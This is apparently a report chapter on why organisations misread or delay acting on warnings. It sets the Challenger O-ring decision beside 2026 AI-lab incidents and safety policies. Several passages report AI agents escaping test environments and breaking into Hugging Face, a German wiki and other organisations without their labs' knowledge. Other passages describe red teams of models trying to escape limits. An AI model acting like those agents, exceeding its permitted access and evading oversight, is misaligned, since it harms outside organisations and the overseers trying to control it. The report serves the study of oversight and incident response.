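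Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI on 10 August to release its logs. OpenAI answered on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because it didn't include the logs. The logs would mainly help to show what the agents did. To learn what the staff believed on 27 June, an investigator would need the staff's messages and the notes on the incident. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind, and that review would be the natural place to publish those messages and notes.

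METR's work helps in judging whether the early misreadings were unreasonable, because even afterwards careful readers drew different conclusions from the agents' records. OpenAI's technical report explains the break-in mostly as agents looking for solutions they could copy. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's shorter version includes some of both explanations. METR's team had about 1,300 full records and more than 70,000 messages and files, with AI tools to help sort them. The responders, working on a weekend, had an alarm, a few traces on a server and a test that was due to keep running. They didn't need to know the agents' motives to stop the test, but it would be unfair to expect them to have understood those motives by Saturday evening, when others still disagreed about them in August.

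### Other labs, and a German wiki

Other labs besides OpenAI also learned late what their models had done. The Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their most advanced AI got out of a test environment and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. Anthropic made its disclosure at the end of July, when Anadolu Agency reported that the company's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Google followed in September.

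For Anthropic, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. A test of an AI agent normally produces a record of its actions as it runs, so the evidence probably existed from April. If nobody opened the records until July, the delay was almost entirely information lag, and faster reading by people or software would have prevented it. If an engineer opened one in April and assumed that the company named in it was an invented target, as targets in such tests usually are, the delay was interpretation lag, and more reading by people with the same assumption wouldn't have helped. The phrase "without their knowledge" is consistent with either explanation, and the dates of the breach and the announcement aren't enough to tell which happened. The same is true for Google.

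In September, Nolan (2026) reported a second OpenAI case in Fortune, in which a group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events much like those at Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Those employees had the information and seem to have understood it, so the company's interests, legal caution or an unfinished investigation probably explain the delay in telling outsiders better than interpretation lag does.

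Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to safety, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI. He blamed very bad security and sloppy training, but thought other AI companies weren't much better. The Times counts a dozen or so incidents at OpenAI, the most known at any lab. This may be partly because OpenAI ran more tests with more persistent agents, and partly because it searched harder afterwards, going back through millions of old records once it knew what to look for. A lab that has never searched its records this way would have fewer incidents to report, even if its agents had behaved the same way.

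## Why safety warnings are heard and not acted on

The two OpenAI employees who emailed their executives about weak monitoring got an answer, but the tests went ahead. Investigators have reconstructed a similar case from 1986 almost hour by hour. On 28 January that year, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. Managers at Thiokol and NASA discussed the recommendation with them for about two and a half hours, then launched anyway.

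Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. The rings had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, while pressure inside the rocket was bending the joint open. If hot gas got past both rings, the rocket would probably burst. After each flight, engineers checked the boosters they recovered from the sea for erosion, where gas had burned away part of a ring, and blow-by, where gas had passed a ring before it sealed and left soot behind it.

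### The night before the launch

The main participants testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst blow-by anyone had seen. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, had found black grease between its rings. He argued that cold, hard rubber would be slower to fill the gap, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F.

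The managers at NASA's Marshall center, which ran the booster programme, had technical objections. Blow-by had also occurred on a launch in October 1985 with the rings at 75°F (24°C), so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, cited two bench tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it.

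Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, explained the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, approved the launch. When the call resumed, Thiokol said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Marshall's managers accepted this case for launching, although they had just rejected a case for waiting that was also inconclusive.

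Lund told the commission how he came to change his mind. In every earlier review, Thiokol had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said of that evening, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the reversal until several days later.

No engineer could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held the next morning, so the engineers could not have proved that cold joints always fail. They were claiming that cold made failure more likely, and a year of evidence for that would not have shown that this launch would fail.

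Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. In a defence of the engineers, Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote one Thiokol engineer who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in his right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Hardy may have been sincere, because a manager who doesn't believe that cold adds any risk won't feel that he is asking for proof of danger.

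The officials with the final say over the launch heard none of this. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about rough seas that might prevent NASA from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought managers at his level had settled the matter. Aldrich and his superiors failed to act because they lacked the information, but the managers on the earlier call with the engineers had the evidence and interpreted it differently from them.

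### How burnt seals became acceptable

The joint's designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. According to the Rogers Commission, a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it, and a Marshall engineer, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with a ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). After more erosion in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A test ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, and NASA agreed to keep flying on that margin of about 5%.

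In April 1985 an O-ring in the joint at the rocket's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, because it had never sealed. That joint had a better back-up seal than the others, and NASA blamed an inadequate leak test. Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve or explain a problem before the next flight. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last launch.

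The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this sort of history the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standards. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes a cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeatedly went through. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, and hardly anyone went back to the original expectation of no damage. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers' repeated fixes seemed to work, since the shuttle kept returning.

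The engineers also had a good explanation for much of the damage. NASA had raised the air pressure in its leak test to make sure that the rings sealed. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas came through the holes at ignition. At the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 56% at the next and 88% at the highest. Everyone involved knew about this effect. Like the executive who thinks vendors train their agents on the trial tasks, people who already expect damage learn little from seeing more of it, so damage from cold could easily go unnoticed among damage from the leak test.

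Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next round seem safer. But the 24 safe flights had established little. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 25 per flight, all 24 would still return safely 38% of the time. If it was 1 in 1,000, they would do so 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two is only 2.6, so the flight history was weaker evidence of safety than one passed trial was of the coding agent's ability.

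In December 1982, NASA formally recorded that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent open, so losing the first ring could mean losing the crew. Three years later, on the night before the launch, managers still held the clearly outdated belief that the second ring would seal if the first didn't, and this was one of Thiokol's two main reasons for going ahead. They did have an argument for it. Marshall's managers thought the 1982 change covered only rare combinations of badly fitting parts, and Boisjoly himself trusted the second ring for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. He feared that cold would delay the first ring's sealing beyond that point.

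### Vaughan and the commission

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, at Marshall's urging and against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

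Vaughan disagreed. According to a summary by Psych Safety, she found that nobody had broken any rules or knowingly risked lives. The managers had made a mistake that was fairly ordinary given how their organisation worked. In this report's terms, she attributed the decision to interpretation lag rather than to the conflict of interest the commission had found.

Some of the commission's own evidence supports her. Hardy said openly that he wouldn't overrule Thiokol. On 27 January NASA had already put off the launch by a day because of crosswinds, so its managers were willing to delay. They had a written limit for wind but none for the temperature of the joints.

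Vaughan's claim about rules is harder to accept. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, and the commission found that managers at that level apparently didn't know one existed. Thiokol's reversal also fits the commission's account better than hers. Its managers changed their recommendation within half an hour, with no new flight data, just after their largest customer had called the original recommendation appalling. Mason said the remark made little difference to him and that he relied on an old test in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed. He may have believed that, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Vaughan's explanation works well for the years in which the damage came to be accepted as normal, but it doesn't explain the decision on the evening before the launch as well.

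The two accounts also overlap. PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site run by an American health agency, notes that Vaughan also blamed knowledge being scattered among separate groups that did not share what they knew. The commission criticised Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers wanted them to show that the pictures were necessary, which was difficult to do without seeing the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as the engineers at Thiokol had. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing the two accidents, Vaughan explains that every mission had anomalies on many parts, so neither foam strikes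 nor eroded O-rings stood out as signals of danger.

### The chart nobody drew

On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers looked at the temperatures of past flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. The commission that investigated the accident included those flights in its analysis, which counted damage at the joints between booster segments.

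| Temperature of the rings at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

One flight's boosters sank, which leaves 23 flights with known results. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the commission knew what it was looking for when it drew the line between warm and cold.

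In his book *Visual Explanations*, the design critic Edward Tufte blamed the engineers for this omission. He argued that none of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and that one good scatterplot would have stopped the launch. He called the mismatch between their task and their charts "scandalous".

Robison and colleagues, including Boisjoly, make three main replies to Tufte. The engineers didn't have the temperatures for all the launches, though they had tried to get them. They were worried about blow-by, because a ring that never seals is worse than one that seals and then loses some rubber, but Tufte's chart combines all kinds of damage into one score. His chart also mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which could differ by more than ten degrees. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the first point, if true, is enough to answer the charge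 of incompetence.

Tufte was right that the analysis was missing and that it mattered. The commission agreed, but it held NASA and Thiokol responsible for not having done it, whereas Tufte blamed a few engineers who had an afternoon to prepare. The scatterplot also probably would not have stopped the launch. Every flight on it had returned safely, and the coldest was more than 20 degrees warmer than the proposed launch, so a manager could still have asked for proof of failure.

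Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated the risk of launching Challenger in the cold, using only data that existed before the accident. They applied logistic regression, which fits a curve for how the chance of an event changes with some quantity, to relate ring damage to temperature in the 23 earlier launches. They then estimated how likely the damage was to lead to a disaster. At 31°F, the temperature of the joints at launch, they put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. However, they did this analysis after the accident, when everyone knew to study temperature.

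NASA's managers would have had trouble using a numerical estimate of risk even if someone had produced one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to calculating risks as probabilities and quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

### When a small probability is enough

People can often agree on what to do about a warning without agreeing on whether it is true. Let p be the probability that the harm will happen, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of preventing it. Ignoring the warning costs pL on average, and acting on it costs C. Acting is cheaper when

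pL > C, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting on a warning costs less than ignoring it.

Suppose someone at the invented company warns that the coding agent will destroy something irreplaceable once it has permission to change files. A separate backup costs $10,000 (C) and losing the files would cost $500,000 (L), so the threshold, C/L, is 2%. The executive finds the warning far-fetched and keeps her estimate of the risk at 5%. She should still buy the backup, because doing nothing costs $25,000 on average. A colleague who spent a month raising her estimate to 50% would improve her understanding, but the right decision would be the same.

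Acting seldom removes a risk entirely. If acting costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q, it is worth doing when (p − q)L > C. Dalal and colleagues estimated that waiting for warmer weather would have lowered the risk by 11 percentage points, so waiting was worthwhile if it cost less than 11% of the potential loss to NASA of seven people and a shuttle. A delay of a few hours or days would surely have cost less than that.

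But Mulloy took the recommendation as a permanent rule that might keep the shuttle on the ground until April, a far more serious consequence than a delay of a few hours. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had talked of waiting until noon or later the next day. By the evening the engineers were recommending a minimum temperature, and the two sides were apparently weighing the consequences of different decisions. Arguing about the rubber might not have revealed this.

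The formula also assumes that someone is willing to state p. Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern, and others treated that as a weakness in his case. But when the threshold for acting is low, a rough lower bound on p is enough. He could have said that he didn't know the probability but was confident it was above 2%, though nobody asked him to.

### What a warning should contain

Boisjoly had written a much stronger warning six months earlier. In a memo to Lund on 31 July 1985, he wrote that the accepted position of flying without fear of failure while working on a better seal was mistaken. He explained that the April flight had changed the situation and that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. He asked for a team to solve the problem.

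Within three weeks Lund announced the task force that Boisjoly's memo had requested. The managers had complied, at least in name, but by October the task force's members were complaining of constant obstruction. Boisjoly hadn't, however, asked the managers to stop flying. Another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

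The briefing that Thiokol and Marshall gave to NASA headquarters on 19 August 1985 had a similar weakness. They covered every case of erosion and described the lack of a good second seal as most critical, but they also advised that it was safe to continue flying. The commission thought that the history of erosion alone should have led headquarters to act before the next flight, though a busy official could reasonably have relied on the advice.

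These cases suggest that a warning needs four things besides evidence. The table shows what each might have looked like the night before the launch.

| Part of the warning | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption it contradicts | If the first ring is slow to seal, the second will hold |
| What each view predicts | If cold matters, the coldest flights had the most blow-by. If it doesn't, they look like the rest |
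| The decision requested | Postpone this launch until the joints reach 53°F, and discuss a permanent rule later |
| The date | Before 9:38 tomorrow morning |

Naming the assumption makes it harder for readers to fit new facts into their old picture. From the predictions, both sides know what to look up, and in this case the answer was already in the flight records. If the decision is specific, someone can estimate its cost and compare that with the risk. Without a date, a manager can agree with everything and put the matter on next month's agenda.

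Experiments support part of this. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty study described earlier, in which students accepted evidence that supported their views and found fault with the rest. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction, known as "consider the opposite", reduced the bias much more than the first. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had the same result. Materials that made the opposite possibility obvious also helped, even when people weren't told to think about it.

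That last finding is encouraging for people who write warnings, because they control the materials but not the reader's attitude. It also suggests that asking readers to keep an open mind doesn't help. But the participants had no launch date or customer, and the experimenters measured judgements rather than decisions with serious consequences. The experiments didn't test whether requests and dates help.

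At Marshall, Hardy and Mulloy could easily have asked themselves whether they would have accepted the same charts from a contractor who wanted to launch at 26°F and had never flown below 53°F. In an ordinary review, they would probably have sent the contractor back for more data.

### The cost of false alarms

A threshold of 2% means acting on many warnings that turn out to be wrong. If every warning has exactly a 2% chance of being right, 49 out of 50 precautions will prove unnecessary. Each was worth taking, but the people who took them will remember the 49 that seemed wasted. They may then start to ignore warnings, a response known as alarm fatigue. Washington had gone through three alerts in 1941 before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

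The calculation can include alarm fatigue. Suppose that each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to act on the next real one. With L = 50, that adds 0.5 to the cost of a false alarm and raises the threshold from 2% to about 3%. The executive whose estimate is 5% should still buy the backup. If each false alarm makes staff five points less likely to respond, the threshold is 6.7%, and she should not. So a leader who ignores a warning above the simple threshold may be protecting the company's ability to respond to a better one. But she should be able to roughly estimate that effect, because otherwise she could use it to dismiss any warning.

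*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats choosing a warning threshold as an optimisation problem, drawing on a study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles that NASA invited after Challenger. Lowering the threshold catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms, so the best setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

A less disruptive first response eases the conflict. When OpenAI's monitoring tool reported the network scan on 27 June, someone could have spent an hour reading the agents' message board before the staff decided whether to stop the tests. If that was a hundredth as disruptive as halting the tests, it was justified at a hundredth of the probability of danger needed to justify a halt, provided that the messages would have revealed the danger in time. People also resent a wasted hour less than a wasted week, so a false alarm does less to make them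 ignore the next one.

### Letters and resignations at AI labs

Staff who think their leaders aren't listening sometimes go public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed.

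The order of events makes it difficult to credit the letter for the steps OpenAI took in 2024. In mid-May, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling systems smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Within days, journalists revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI promised not to enforce those terms. At the end of May it created a safety committee on its board. All this happened before the letter appeared. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that October, but by then whistleblowers had also complained to the financial regulator, and a senator had started asking questions.

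The signatories asked for a right to warn. Their letter contained little evidence about any particular system, and they argued that confidentiality prevented them from sharing such evidence. The letter is a poor test of interpretation lag because a leader could accept every request without changing any belief about the technology, or refuse them all while agreeing with the signatories about the danger.

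Outsiders can treat a letter as evidence, though usually weak evidence. In a company with thousands of employees, a dozen could easily be worried enough to sign one whether or not the danger was serious. If the chance of such a letter is 90% in a dangerous company and 60% in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a reader's estimate that the company is dangerous from 10% to about 14%. A resignation can count for more when the person had unusual access or gave up a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, believing that this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right. When people resign, the company also loses those most likely to object the next time.

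*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, addressed the speed of development itself. Its effect is even harder to isolate, because in the same month OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By the end of July the company had stopped all use of the model responsible, and it later said it had slowed some of its development. The break-in is enough to explain both changes. To find out whether the letter also had an effect, someone would need to compare the labs' plans from just before and after it, or find a lab that received the letter and had no incident of its own.

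Leaders may also hear a warning, believe it and still have reason not to act, because they bear the cost of acting while much of the loss would fall on other people. If C = 1 and L = 50, as before, but the lab itself would bear only a tenth of the loss, the threshold is still 2% for society but 1/5, or 20%, for the lab. Its leaders and its worried staff could then read the evidence in the same way and both put the danger at 10%, yet only the staff would want to stop.

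## Rules and structures that could shorten the lag in AI labs

A measure that shortens one kind of delay may not shorten another. A better alarm gets evidence to leaders sooner, but they may still misread it. A director who would interpret the evidence correctly can't do so if it is left out of the slides. The table sorts the main measures at AI labs by the delay they could shorten.

| Measure | Delay it could shorten | Position at the start of December 2026 |
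|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's written capability thresholds | Interpretation | In use, voluntary, five versions of the policy in 2026 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Action | Dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's written capability thresholds | Interpretation | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety review before each stage | Interpretation and action | In use, according to OpenAI |
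| Outside evaluators working inside labs | Interpretation | Begun at Anthropic in October, agreed at OpenAI in November |
| White House accord on outside assessment | Interpretation | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models | Interpretation | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive |
| Whistleblower protection in California | Information | Law since 1 January 2026 |
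| EU protection for people who report breaches of its AI Act | Information | Law since 2 August 2026 |

### Thresholds set in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out which dangerous capabilities each company should test for and which safeguards each capability requires. They are meant to settle what a test result means before anyone has a reason to argue about it. In the invented company, the executive and the engineer could have agreed in January to review the hiring plan once the coding agent completed half of its half-day jobs.

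In March the agent completes 31% of the jobs, which is below the rule's threshold of half, so they do nothing. But with three attempts at each job it would complete about 67%. Whoever chose the threshold assumed one attempt per job, and they still act on that old assumption because it is built into the rule.

In October 2024, after the policy's first year, Anthropic found a similar gap in its own tests (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests hadn't let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or hadn't asked it to reason step by step, so a model could fall below a threshold in testing and be above it in use. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and began keeping track of these gaps.

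At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between labs. A limit based on perplexity alone would preserve a view of AI that predates such reasoning, though OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

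Thresholds are also hardest to apply when a model gets close to them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

Anthropic has since redefined some thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company should be able to correct a badly drawn threshold as it learns more, but it also has a reason to move one it is about to cross. Outsiders could judge such changes better if the company reported its latest model's results against both the old and new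 definitions.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February and dropped the pledge to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that falls behind can do less for safety. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

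In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defends it, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The policy had always said that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably, and that this was Anthropic's fault. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, says many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

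If Anthropic's leaders had expected rivals to match the pledge and then learned that they wouldn't, they dropped it after correcting an outdated belief. But a company that found the pledge too expensive would have given the same explanation. OpenAI already had a similar option. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

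Anthropic later slowed down without the pledge. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

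A voluntary delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Making such policies binding might weaken them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives their lawyers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that labs were still testing.

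### How often to look

The longer a lab waits between reviews, the more its models change. If a capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in the t months between reviews.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
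| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |

A lab that wants to react before a model becomes dangerous has to lower its threshold by the factor that capabilities grow between reviews. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous once it can manage 16-hour jobs, and the length of job that agents can manage doubles every four months. With yearly reviews, the threshold would have to be two hours, which would look absurdly cautious to most of the staff. Quarterly reviews would allow a threshold of nine and a half hours.

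Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Six months allows 1.8-fold growth at the slower pace in the table and 2.8-fold at the faster pace, so a fixed interval can become too long if growth speeds up. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one field weren't designed to show the safety margin its policy called for, because its methods couldn't predict confidently how a larger model would perform.

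Labs could instead review each new model and keep scheduled reviews as a backstop. They could also wait before using a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help make later models more capable, and that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law.

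A two-week wait is shorter than the 23 days between OpenAI's alarm on 27 June and its discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A longer wait would have helped only if somebody had spent it reading the agents' messages.

### Organised dissent

Israel built dissent into its intelligence service after the war of October 1973. Its analysts had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could reach Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But President Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons. The analysts saw Egyptian troops gathering at the Suez Canal and took it for an exercise.

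Israeli military intelligence later set up a devil's advocate office. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, says that experienced officers in the office write papers arguing against the division's assessments. They send these straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts they criticise can't tone the papers down. The office still existed when Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. It may have prevented other surprises, but we can't know how many.

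Experiments suggest that people respond differently to a sincere critic than to one who is only playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a sincere dissenter in a group with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates did. In a companion study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

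Bayes' rule offers one explanation for why a sincere objection can be more informative than a devil's advocate's. If an engineer objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, her objection has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds that a plan is bad. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, though his arguments can.

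An assigned critic may still be better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found in 1986 that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups enjoyed working together more. The participants in these experiments had no product of their own to defend. At a lab, the person chairing a meeting could have everyone write down an estimate beforehand, then ask whoever is furthest from the average to speak first.

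A red team, whose job is to attack the organisation's own defences, produces new evidence as well as arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their limits and contact agents they should be isolated from. Their failure is reassuring only if they tried as hard as a model would in training.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system to find ways past its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system with outsiders who had tried to do the same for rewards. Anthropic counted the goal as completed in October 2026, nearly three months early.

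### What a board can ask for

Nokia appointed a new board in 2012, after years in which frightened managers had hidden delays from their superiors. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) examines how the company came to give up phones in 2013 and concentrate on telecommunications networks. The study drew on 120 interviews, including nine with board members and 19 with the management team, according to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*.

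To rebuild trust, the board set new rules for how directors and managers talked to each other. It also kept asking for alternatives. Managers told the interviewers that having several options made them less afraid of failure, presumably because no one's standing depended on a single plan. One option, adopting Google's Android system, needed so much money that Nokia might have had to sell its networks business, which few people then regarded as the core of the company. The board also made managers look at data that conflicted with their instincts, including how badly the phones were doing. In time, leaving the phone business began to look promising.

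Vuori and Huy explain the change through emotions. People with power over the top managers helped them contain their first reactions, so the managers could consider options they disliked. Others who were less emotionally involved supplied analysis. The managers' feelings about the options then shifted, and they became willing to look further. Of the remedies here, this one addresses interpretation lag most directly.

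It is hard to say how much the board's methods contributed. By 2012 the phone business was failing in ways no manager could hide, so people might have changed their minds on that evidence alone. New directors also bring new beliefs, as the railroads' new chairmen may have done. Vuori and Huy did not study a similar company whose board kept its old habits.

AI labs have oversight bodies that could copy the method. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, regular briefings and the power to request outside review of its risk reports. The trustees would learn little from briefings that contain only one recommended plan. They could ask for the drawbacks of training on schedule, training two weeks later and training with better monitoring, and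 for the strongest evidence against whichever plan the managers prefer.

### Shorter lines inside the company

In the earlier example, 51% of bad news reached the top after passing through three people. Suppose staff can also write directly to a director, and half of all bad news takes that route. If the two routes are independent, about 76% arrives. The real gain would be smaller, because someone who is afraid to tell her manager may also be afraid to tell a director.

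Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed six more incidents in September 2026. Anthropic had added reporting channels earlier that year, along with a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break its policy. The informal option could suit someone who has seen something odd and isn't sure what it means. But a direct channel shortens only information lag, which wasn't the obstacle for the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring, since they had no trouble reaching them.

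A central incident response team can combine weak evidence from different teams. Suppose three teams each start with a 2% estimate that something is seriously wrong, and each sees one odd event with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each team's estimate rises to about 6%, and the team might reasonably close the case. A central team that starts at the same 2%, sees all three events and has grounds to treat them as independent reaches about 36%. Multiplying the ratios would be wrong if one harmless cause explained all three events, so the central team needs people who know the systems well enough to check.

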